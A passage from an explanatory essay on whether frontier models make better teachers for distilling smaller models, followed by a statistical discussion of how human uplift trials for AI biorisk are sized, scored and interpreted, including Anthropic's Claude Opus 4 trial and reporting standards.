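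All three of those teachers were open-source. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, included a closed frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Each teacher produced 10,000 records of an AI agent working on computer tasks, with the same mix of tasks for every teacher. The team trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of records and tested each copy on fixing software, command-line tasks, and an easier set of command-line tasks.

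| Teacher | Fixing software | Command line | Easier command-line tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3% | 8.2% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| GLM 5 | 33.0% | 7.5% | 14.3% | 18.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 28.0% | 8.6% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| GLM 4.6 | 26.0% | 6.4% | 17.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | 3.8% | 10.4% | 11.9% |
| None (untrained student) | 5.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 2.7% |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five models on these tests, but training on its data improved the student model the least. The student's average still more than quadrupled, though data from models that anyone can download raised it more.

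The design slightly favoured GLM 4.7, because Raoof and colleagues had used it as the teacher when they chose the mix of tasks. That doesn't explain why Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5 also did much better than GPT-5.3-Codex. The stated errors of one or two points per test come from repeating the tests, not the training, so small differences near the top of the table mean little, but the gap of more than four points between GPT-5.3-Codex and every other teacher is harder to dismiss.

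The choice of tasks made more difference than the choice of teacher. With GLM 4.7 as the teacher throughout, the student's average ranged from 2.0% with the worst source of tasks to 18.8% with the best. Some of that wider range is expected, since the team tried 95 task sources and only five teachers.

### Why a better model can be a worse teacher

A teacher that reasons briefly may leave out steps that a weaker student needs. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 9,625 questions about long documents, with answers from one of three open-source teachers. The answers included the teacher's reasoning, so the team could compare reasoning length (in tokens) before and after training. The scores come from CL-bench, which tests whether a model can apply rules and facts from a document it is given.

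| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's median reasoning | Student's median reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 22.8% | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| None (untrained student) | – | 13.7% | – | 3,026 |

The students closely matched the length of their teachers' reasoning, but Kimi-K3's student didn't acquire Kimi-K3's ability to get more right with fewer words. In one task, which both teachers passed, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour who helps with a doorbell but refuses personal questions. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens and missed that a question was partly personal. Qwen3.8's student reasoned for 408 tokens, went through the rules one by one and noticed.

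Besides length, another possible explanation is that Qwen3.8's writing was easier for the student to imitate because both models come from the same developer. Longer reasoning didn't always help. In a later stage of the project, a version with a median of 14,398 tokens scored lower than one with a median of 10,481.

*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) gives cleaner evidence about answer length. Its teachers were two versions of Qwen3-8B with nearly equal accuracy, 58.98% and 58.92%. One had extra training to keep its answers short, and its student scored 56.88%, compared with 58.96% for the other teacher's student. The students learned from the teacher's preferences for each token, not from finished answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary distillation.

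The fit between teacher and student seems to matter in general. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) finds, across many pairs of models, that neither a teacher's size nor its scores reliably predict how much a student improves. DeepSeek-R1 often helped a 3-billion-parameter student only a little, while a 4-billion-parameter teacher could be too weak for a 14-billion-parameter student. Teachers from an unfamiliar family, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, also often gave worse results.

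Closed models have a further disadvantage as teachers because developers such as OpenAI don't show users their models' full reasoning. If GPT-5.3-Codex's records contained its actions but little of the reasoning behind them, its student had less to learn from. This might explain the poor result, though the experiment can't confirm it. The comparison would then measure the value of the output customers can see, which is what matters to someone who wants to train on it, but not how much the model could teach if its reasoning were visible.

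### When the stronger teacher wins

A strong teacher can matter a great deal when the weaker one struggles with the task. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes training a model to write formal proofs that Rust programs are correct. The model solved 39% of test problems within 100 attempts when part of its training data came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 15% when that part came from o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. When the model could also debug its proofs, with up to 600 attempts, the figures were 49% and 22%.

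This looks like the case where extra attempts by a weak teacher achieve little. Both teachers generated data with the same procedure, but they may not have produced equal amounts of useful data, because a weaker model usually completes fewer proofs. Both were also closed models, so the result shows that a better teacher helped but doesn't show that the teacher had to be closed.

How much a student model learns can also depend on its teacher's skill at the particular task. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), two teachers of the same size, 8 billion parameters, each wrote summaries to train a student with fewer than a billion. One teacher was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering. Its summaries scored 88.6 on a checklist, compared with 68.8 for the other teacher's. Its student gained 18.7 points over the untrained version, while the other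 student gained 0.6, which could easily be chance. The reasoning model was the better teacher only for summaries.

The best teacher can differ between stages of one model's training, so a ranking of teachers from one stage is a poor guide to another. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher in pretraining than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In later fine-tuning, however, the student models benefited from the more capable Mistral Medium 3.1. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also finds that larger or more heavily trained teachers can produce worse students in pretraining.

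### Data from people

Besides using textbooks, developers can pay people to judge answers instead of training on a model's outputs. The comparison then depends heavily on whether researchers match the number of examples or the cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) matched the cost. They trained three open-source models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs of answers labeled to show which was better. People labeled some of the pairs. A small open-source model wrote the others, and a larger one labeled them.

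A human-marked pair costs an estimated \$1.30 and a synthetic pair about one cent, so \$1,000 buys 769 human-marked pairs or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. In training models to give helpful answers, synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where both were tested. The best human data overtook it only at \$13,000, and only for two of the three student models.

For summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama-3.1-8B's best win rate against reference summaries was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Price can't fully explain this, because Qwen-2.5-7B had a higher win rate with a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic summaries (10,000 to 20,000) than with 12,000 human-marked examples. However, an AI model judged the summaries, and it may have favoured text like its own. It agreed with two human raters roughly as often as they agreed with each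 other, but the raters were on the research team and checked only 50 comparisons per task.

Human data does better when the task is to predict what people do. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?*, trained models to predict which sentences readers would highlight on a web page. They scored the models' rankings of sentences by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the sentences readers highlighted most are near the top.

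Their previous best model, with 3 billion parameters, was trained first on the combined rankings of five frontier models and then on readers' highlights from 819 pages. It scored 0.4349. Another copy of the same base model, trained only on readers' highlights but with 3,160 more pages of them, scored 0.4346. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.022 in favour of the first model to 0.029 in favour of the second, so the two may not be equal.

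They also replaced the old teacher with a combination of seven newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The student improved by 0.0013, which is indistinguishable from zero, while using all 819 pages instead of half of them added 0.0242. But this was a weak test of the new teacher, because the teacher only decided the order of sentences that equal numbers of readers had marked. The swap changed the order of 8% of sentence pairs, and in most of those pairs nobody had marked either sentence. The student also still started from the old teacher's distillation.

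Frontier models had little to teach here. The seven newer models together scored 0.3931 when they ranked the sentences themselves, well below the student trained only on reader data. A teacher did help when reader data was scarce. With only the 819 pages and without starting from a distilled model, using the older models to break ties raised the score by 0.0139 over putting earlier sentences first. Both researchers work for the company that runs the highlighting service, and the company benefits if its data is valuable. However, they fixed the main comparisons in advance and reported where their new models did worse.

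### What released open-source models owe to frontier outputs

The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today* (2026), thinks commentators sometimes exaggerate how much distillation from American frontier models has contributed to the progress of open-source models, especially Chinese ones. He argues that distillation mainly helps early in fine-tuning, when a developer needs examples to get a model into the habit of reasoning or to start on a new subject. Much of the final performance, he says, comes from later data work and reinforcement learning, where the strongest closed models are too expensive to use as teachers on a large scale.

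According to Lambert, Anthropic has said that DeepSeek and other companies used its models in a process resembling reinforcement learning. He doesn't dispute this, but he thinks there were too few examples to have had much effect. He also thinks GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out too early for Anthropic's Fable 5 to have contributed much to their training. These are informed opinions, not experimental results. Evidence that a company collected and used a frontier model's outputs doesn't show how much they helped.

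Experiments that follow distillation with reinforcement learning support part of his argument. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, students distilled from GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 started 3 points apart on CL-bench, but after reinforcement learning they scored 24.5% and 24.6%, so the choice of teacher no longer mattered on that test. On a related test about everyday situations, Qwen3.8's student still led by 13.8% to 9.1%.

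Distillation was still important. Reinforcement learning without it brought the student to only 16.9% on CL-bench. The difference was even greater for Raoof and colleagues' student, which averaged 3.6% after reinforcement learning alone and 21.7% when it trained on GLM 4.7's records first. All of these teachers were open-source, so a developer can depend heavily on distillation without using a closed frontier model.

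However, an open-source teacher may have learned from a closed one. Lambert notes that some Chinese models' outputs identify them as Claude, which he attributes to training on Claude's text. If GLM 4.7 learned from a closed model's outputs, its student benefited from them indirectly, and an open-source control would hide that benefit. Such a control therefore can't measure how much open-source models have gained from frontier outputs over the years.

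Answering that historical question requires training the same released model again without those outputs. Suppose the original scores 60 on a test, a copy trained with an open-source teacher's answers to the same training questions scores 58, and a copy trained without any teacher's answers scores 45. The closed model's outputs then added 2 points over the open-source teacher's, even if every example in the early fine-tuning came from the closed model. Lambert's essay contains no such comparison.

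Outsiders can seldom test this, because most developers don't publish their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) would be a good starting point, because the project is unusually open and discloses its use of closed models' outputs. *Olmo 3* replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Researchers could replace them again with an open-source model's answers and repeat the later training. This would test the value of the fine-tuning answers, but it wouldn't remove any AI-written web text from the model's earlier training data.

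### When the source matters

The data source probably matters most when the alternatives rarely contain a successful example. A frontier model may then be the only practical source of worked solutions. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini, for example, Sonnet was nearly the only source of successful Rust proofs. Lambert expects the same pattern in new subjects where closed models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

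Once several models can do the task reasonably well, a higher score no longer reliably means a better teacher. Clear steps, visible reasoning and a style that suits the student model can then matter more, and open-source models often provide them. Before training, a team can check whether this applies by running the best open-source model several times on each question in a sample of the training set. If it solves most of them at least once, the frontier model's extra ability may add little to the training data.

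## How should a difference, or the lack of one, be read?

Suppose a frontier model raises the success rate on a hard task from 1% to 4%, and on a moderate task from 40% to 70%. The moderate task has the larger gain in percentage points (30 versus 3), but the hard task sounds more worrying when the gains are given as ratios, because its success rate quadruples while the other less than doubles. The table below adds an easy task and shows how many people each arm would need for an 80% chance of detecting each gain.

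| Task | Success without and with the model | Difference | Ratio of successes | Ratio of failures | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% and 4% | 3 points | 4 | 0.97 | 420 |
| Moderate | 40% and 70% | 30 points | 1.75 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Easy | 95% and 98% | 3 points | 1.03 | 0.4 | 590 |

On the easy task, the model prevents 60% of failures, a larger share than on the other two tasks, but the ratio of successes barely changes.

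The difference is the better measure for predicting how many more people will succeed. If 1,000 people attempt each task, the model adds 30 successes on the hard task and 300 on the moderate one. This prediction holds only if unaided people in the real world succeed about as often as the control group did. People attempting misuse probably succeed much less often, because trial tasks are usually easier than real ones. Suppose one person in 10,000 would manage the real task alone. Adding the hard task's difference of 3 percentage points would mean about one in 33 succeeds with the model, which is hard to believe. Multiplying by the ratio of four instead gives four in 10,000, which is plausible. This is a good reason to use ratios in risk assessments, although nobody can check that the ratio stays the same as tasks get harder.

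Ratios are also unstable when successes are rare. With 100 people per arm, one success without the model and four with it give a ratio of 4. One more chance success in the control group would halve the ratio to 2, while the difference would only fall from 3 percentage points to 2. Reports should therefore include the raw counts.

When nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds at a task, even a helpful model changes few results, so a trial needs hundreds of people to detect the change. Hong and colleagues had both problems in their laboratory trial. Cloning and virus production were much harder for novices than expert opinion and pilot tests had suggested, while far more of the control group grew cells than the team expected. They recommend larger pilot studies to estimate how many people succeed unaided. Including tasks of several difficulties would also help, because at least one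 is likely to be neither too easy nor too hard.

### Too few people to tell

In the laboratory trial, 6.6% of the internet-only arm completed all three core tasks. By the sample-size formula used earlier for a three-arm trial, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2% at the 5% significance level takes about

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.066 \times 0.934 + 0.132 \times 0.868}{(0.132 - 0.066)^2} \approx 320$$

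people per arm. The 7.85 comes from two requirements. A difference is significant at this level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. For 80% of trials to clear that bar, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors above it, and $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$ is about 7.85.

Hong and colleagues had 76 people in one arm and 77 in the other. A trial of that size has only about a 28% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The team had planned for a much wider gap, which a trial with about 75 people per arm would have a 90% chance of detecting. They also planned one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement and need fewer people, but even with these, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would have taken about 250 people per arm.

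Kelly and colleagues, in their May 2026 guidelines for randomised trials in AI evaluation, recommend a much stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about what AI does, because they worry that false positives in a young field will set bad precedents. At that level, detecting the same doubling would take about 540 people per arm. Their caution is reasonable when a company claims that its product makes workers faster. But when the question is whether a model helps people do something dangerous, missing a real uplift may do more harm than a false alarm, and a stricter level makes such misses more common. Kelly and colleagues partly meet this objection by asking researchers to treat significance as a matter of degree and label evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" instead of passing or failing it.

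Small trials can also exaggerate the effects they find. If five of 76 people succeed without the model, about 13 of 77 must succeed with it for the difference to be significant, which is a ratio of about 2.6. If the true ratio is 2, a significant result from a trial of this size will usually overstate it.

A significant result is also weaker evidence when it is one of many comparisons. If a model has no effect, a team that tests it on five unrelated tasks has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant difference. The significant result for growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session, was one of about a dozen comparisons of success rates. It therefore deserves some caution, although the AI arm also completed the task faster.

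Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing whether a model helps one group of people more than another takes about four times as many participants as testing whether it helps at all. Few uplift trials are large enough to settle whether novices or experts gain more.

### What a null result rules out

"No significant difference" means that chance could easily have produced the observed difference, not that the true difference is zero. For the three core tasks, Hong and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.759. If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time, which is not the same as a 76% probability that the models were useless.

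The confidence interval is more informative. The observed ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the AI models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

The upper limit is 2.62 times the unaided rate, or about 17% if 6.6% of novices complete the work unaided. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a fivefold or tenfold increase for these novices, tasks and mid-2025 models. A rough calculation from the same counts gives an interval from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

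The forecasters predicted that 12% of people would finish without models and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25. The trial doesn't rule out that ratio, which lies inside the interval. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would finish, with or without models, but they may have been right about how much the models would multiply that number.

The upper limit here is based on nine successes. It happens to match the upper limit of the pooled estimate for a new task, which comes from a statistical model. For the core tasks together, that model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

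Researchers who want to show that a model adds little should use an equivalence test. In an ordinary test, they assume there is no difference and look for evidence against that assumption. In an equivalence test, they choose the smallest uplift that would matter, assume the true uplift is at least that large, and look for evidence against that. They can conclude that the uplift is too small to matter only if the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold they chose. Equivalence tests usually have a lower limit too, but safety studies need only the upper one, because a model that makes attackers less effective is not a safety concern.

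Hong and colleagues' upper limit of 2.62 would have passed if they had decided in advance that the smallest uplift of concern was a tripling, but failed if they had chosen a doubling. Choosing this threshold after seeing the result would make the test worthless, since anyone could pick one that the result passes, such as 3.

An equivalence test also removes the incentive to run a small trial. A developer that tests ten people will probably find no significant difference, however much its model helps, but the confidence interval would be so wide that the trial would almost certainly fail an equivalence test. To have an 80% chance of showing that models don't double a 6.6% success rate, a trial needs about 220 people per arm if the models make no difference, and more than 500 per arm if they raise the rate to 8.6%.

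### Scoring that favours one arm

A large, well-run trial can still give the wrong answer if the scoring favours one arm. This can happen when researchers base the marking scheme on a frontier model's answers. Suppose a team asks a model for a perfect answer and turns it into a list of 20 points. Any good answer needs 14 of them, and the other 6 are optional points that the model tends to include, such as particular alternatives. People in both arms make 7 of the 14 essential points. Those with the model also make 5 of the other 6, while the control group makes 1. The scores are 12 and 8 out of 20, so the model appears to improve performance by half, although it didn't help people make more of the essential points.

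Similarly, a student model trained on the frontier model's answers may pick up that model's habits and score well on a marking scheme based on those habits, while an identical copy trained on a textbook loses marks for equally good answers.

The best remedy is for experts to write the marking scheme without seeing any model's answer and to accept more than one correct approach. They can test it on good answers written without AI. If these answers keep losing the same marks, those marks probably depend on a particular style or method. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state who wrote the scheme and whether anyone checked it.

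Graders may also reward long, polished answers, and Kelly and colleagues warn that AI can raise scores this way without improving the work. Researchers can look for this effect within the control group, where no answer came from a model. If each extra 100 words there goes with 2 more marks, and the AI group's answers average 150 words longer, length might explain about 3 marks of the gap. This is probably an overestimate, because longer answers often contain more correct information.

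A word limit and a fixed answer format would make the two arms' work look more alike. Graders should also mark specific content instead of giving an overall impression. Kelly and colleagues recommend measuring how well graders agree and setting a minimum, such as 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. However, graders can agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. If the grader is an AI model, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to name it and say whether they compared its marks with those of people or another automated grader.

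Whether a study measures partial progress or only completed tasks can change its result. The laboratory trial found no gain in completed core tasks, but the AI arm did better on preregistered intermediate milestones for every task except virus production. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible if they only need more time, but less so if they are stuck at a step where the models give wrong advice.

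Suppose a task has six steps. People with a model usually complete five and people without it complete three, but nobody in either arm completes the sixth. The trial will show a large uplift if it gives partial credit and none if it counts only completed tasks. The lack of completed tasks matters most for judging what people can do with today's model, but the five steps are a useful warning about what they could do with next year's. Researchers should choose one of these measures as the main outcome before the trial and report both.

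Researchers sometimes have to change the scoring later. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for successful virus production to a fifth of its original level, because they had not been able to supply enough material for participants to reach it. They made the change before they knew who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen a threshold to favour either one. Kelly and colleagues would also have researchers report the results under both the old and the new rule.

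### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used the ratio from a small written trial when it decided how strongly to protect Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the model's system card, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other groups also had Claude Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed marking scheme. In an account of its testing, Anthropic explains that it chose the internet for its control because it was the "most easily accessible alternative".

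| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out needing ASL-3, its third level of protection. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3.

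Other evidence also contributed, including the finding by Deloitte's testers that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous capability. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 knowledge questions, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

Anthropic's policy requires stronger protection unless the company has determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. This follows the logic of an equivalence test, because the stronger protection applies when the result is uncertain. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic explained that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed this protection.

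Anthropic doesn't explain what "± 13%" means. If it is the standard deviation of individual scores, and each arm had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7, so we can't conclude from the ratio of 2.53 that the true figure is below 2.8. If the 13% is a standard error, the interval is much wider.

The upper threshold is harder to defend. As Ho and Berg (2025) of the research institute Epoch AI point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a gain of 0.8, would require a score of 105%. If scores can't exceed 100%, no model could have reached either threshold, and the trial could only have been reassuring or inconclusive. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores, so outsiders can't tell whether 100%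 was the maximum.

They also can't check the marking scheme, and the ratio depends heavily on it. Suppose 10 percentage points of every group's score came from items that anyone would get right. Without those points, the scores would be 15 and 53, and the ratio would rise from 2.5 to 3.5, well above the 2.8 threshold, while the difference would still be 38 points. Deloitte also updated the scheme between rounds of testing and gave the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 a ratio of 1.53 under the new version. Ratios from different versions of the scheme can't safely be compared.

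Anthropic also does not state in its description of the trial whether it assigned people at random, what they already knew about biology, or whether Deloitte's graders knew who had used Claude. These details matter a lot with groups this small, since two unusually able people could noticeably shift an average.

A score of 63% also didn't mean that the plans would have worked, because every participant made at least one critical error. Counting only plans without such an error would have given zero in every group. The trial is evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have carried them out. Anthropic acknowledges that written trials are much weaker stand-ins for real attempts, but says it kept a similar threshold to be cautious.

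Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is justified, but note that publishing details such as the range of scores would hardly help an attacker. They don't think existing tests provide strong evidence that models can help amateurs build biological weapons, but they consider Anthropic's precaution largely justified because those tests don't rule out the danger either. Their reading of the trial is fair. Anthropic was also more open than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

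### What authors should report about controls

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover what developers should disclose when they test a model on chemical or biological questions, and a reviewer can give a full point, half a point or nothing for each. The criteria apply to benchmarks, where the model's score is usually compared with those of human experts. An appendix gives provisional advice on uplift trials. Kelly and colleagues' 33 guidelines cover how to run and report randomised trials with people.

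| Aspect of the control | STREAM | 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and time | Time allowed and resources available | Type of control, reasons for choosing it, and the comparison named in the title |
| People | Number, qualifications and recruitment | Expertise and experience with AI, measured before assignment |
| Compliance | Steps taken to prevent rule-breaking, and how well they worked (provisional) | Records of actual AI use, with everyone analysed in their assigned arm |
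| Scoring | Graders' backgrounds and level of agreement | Graders who don't know the arms, and one marking scheme for both |
| Interpretation | Scores that would indicate or exclude a dangerous capability, and when the developer chose them | Effect size with its interval, and the smallest effect that would matter |

STREAM measures only how much a developer discloses. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it clearly enough for readers to see the faults. This limits what a high score means, but it makes the standard easier to apply consistently. If details are too sensitive to publish, a developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print its statement in the report. Anthropic could have handled its marking scheme this way. McCaslin and colleagues mention the Opus 4 trial as an example of a kind of test that is valuable, but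 less so if outsiders can't examine the methods.

If a developer has no human comparison, STREAM asks it to explain why and to offer another reference point, such as an earlier model's score. Comparing with earlier models brings back the "boiling frog" problem, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge.

The 2026 guidelines are more demanding. For example, Kelly and colleagues want both arms to use the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group, so that the benefits of a more convenient interface aren't mistaken for better help. This suits a comparison between two chatbots better than one with an internet-only control, because people without AI would use an ordinary browser, and convenience may be part of what a chatbot adds. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that smaller teams may struggle to meet all the guidelines, and that nobody has yet tested whether following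 them produces better research.

### Choosing a control for a decision

Neither document specifies which control to use, because the right choice depends on the decision the comparison is meant to inform. For example, a comparison meant to guide spending on defences outside the model doesn't have to include the newest frontier model.

| Decision | What the comparison group should have | What to look for |
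|---|---|---|
| Release a closed model | The web without AI | An upper limit on uplift that is below a threshold set in advance |
| Release an open-source model | The best open-source model already available, with a second group that has only the web | The uplift this release adds, and the total from AI so far |
| Add or remove a safeguard | Whatever blocked users would turn to, often the best unprotected model | The difference in success rates |
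| Fund defences outside the model | The web without AI, compared with the best open-source model | The uplift that safeguards on closed models can't prevent |
| Fund a larger trial | The same tools as the planned control group, in a pilot | The unaided success rate, which determines how many people the trial needs |
| Fund training on a frontier model's outputs | For an identical student model, an open-source model's answers to the same questions | The extra points gained, with the spread across several training runs |
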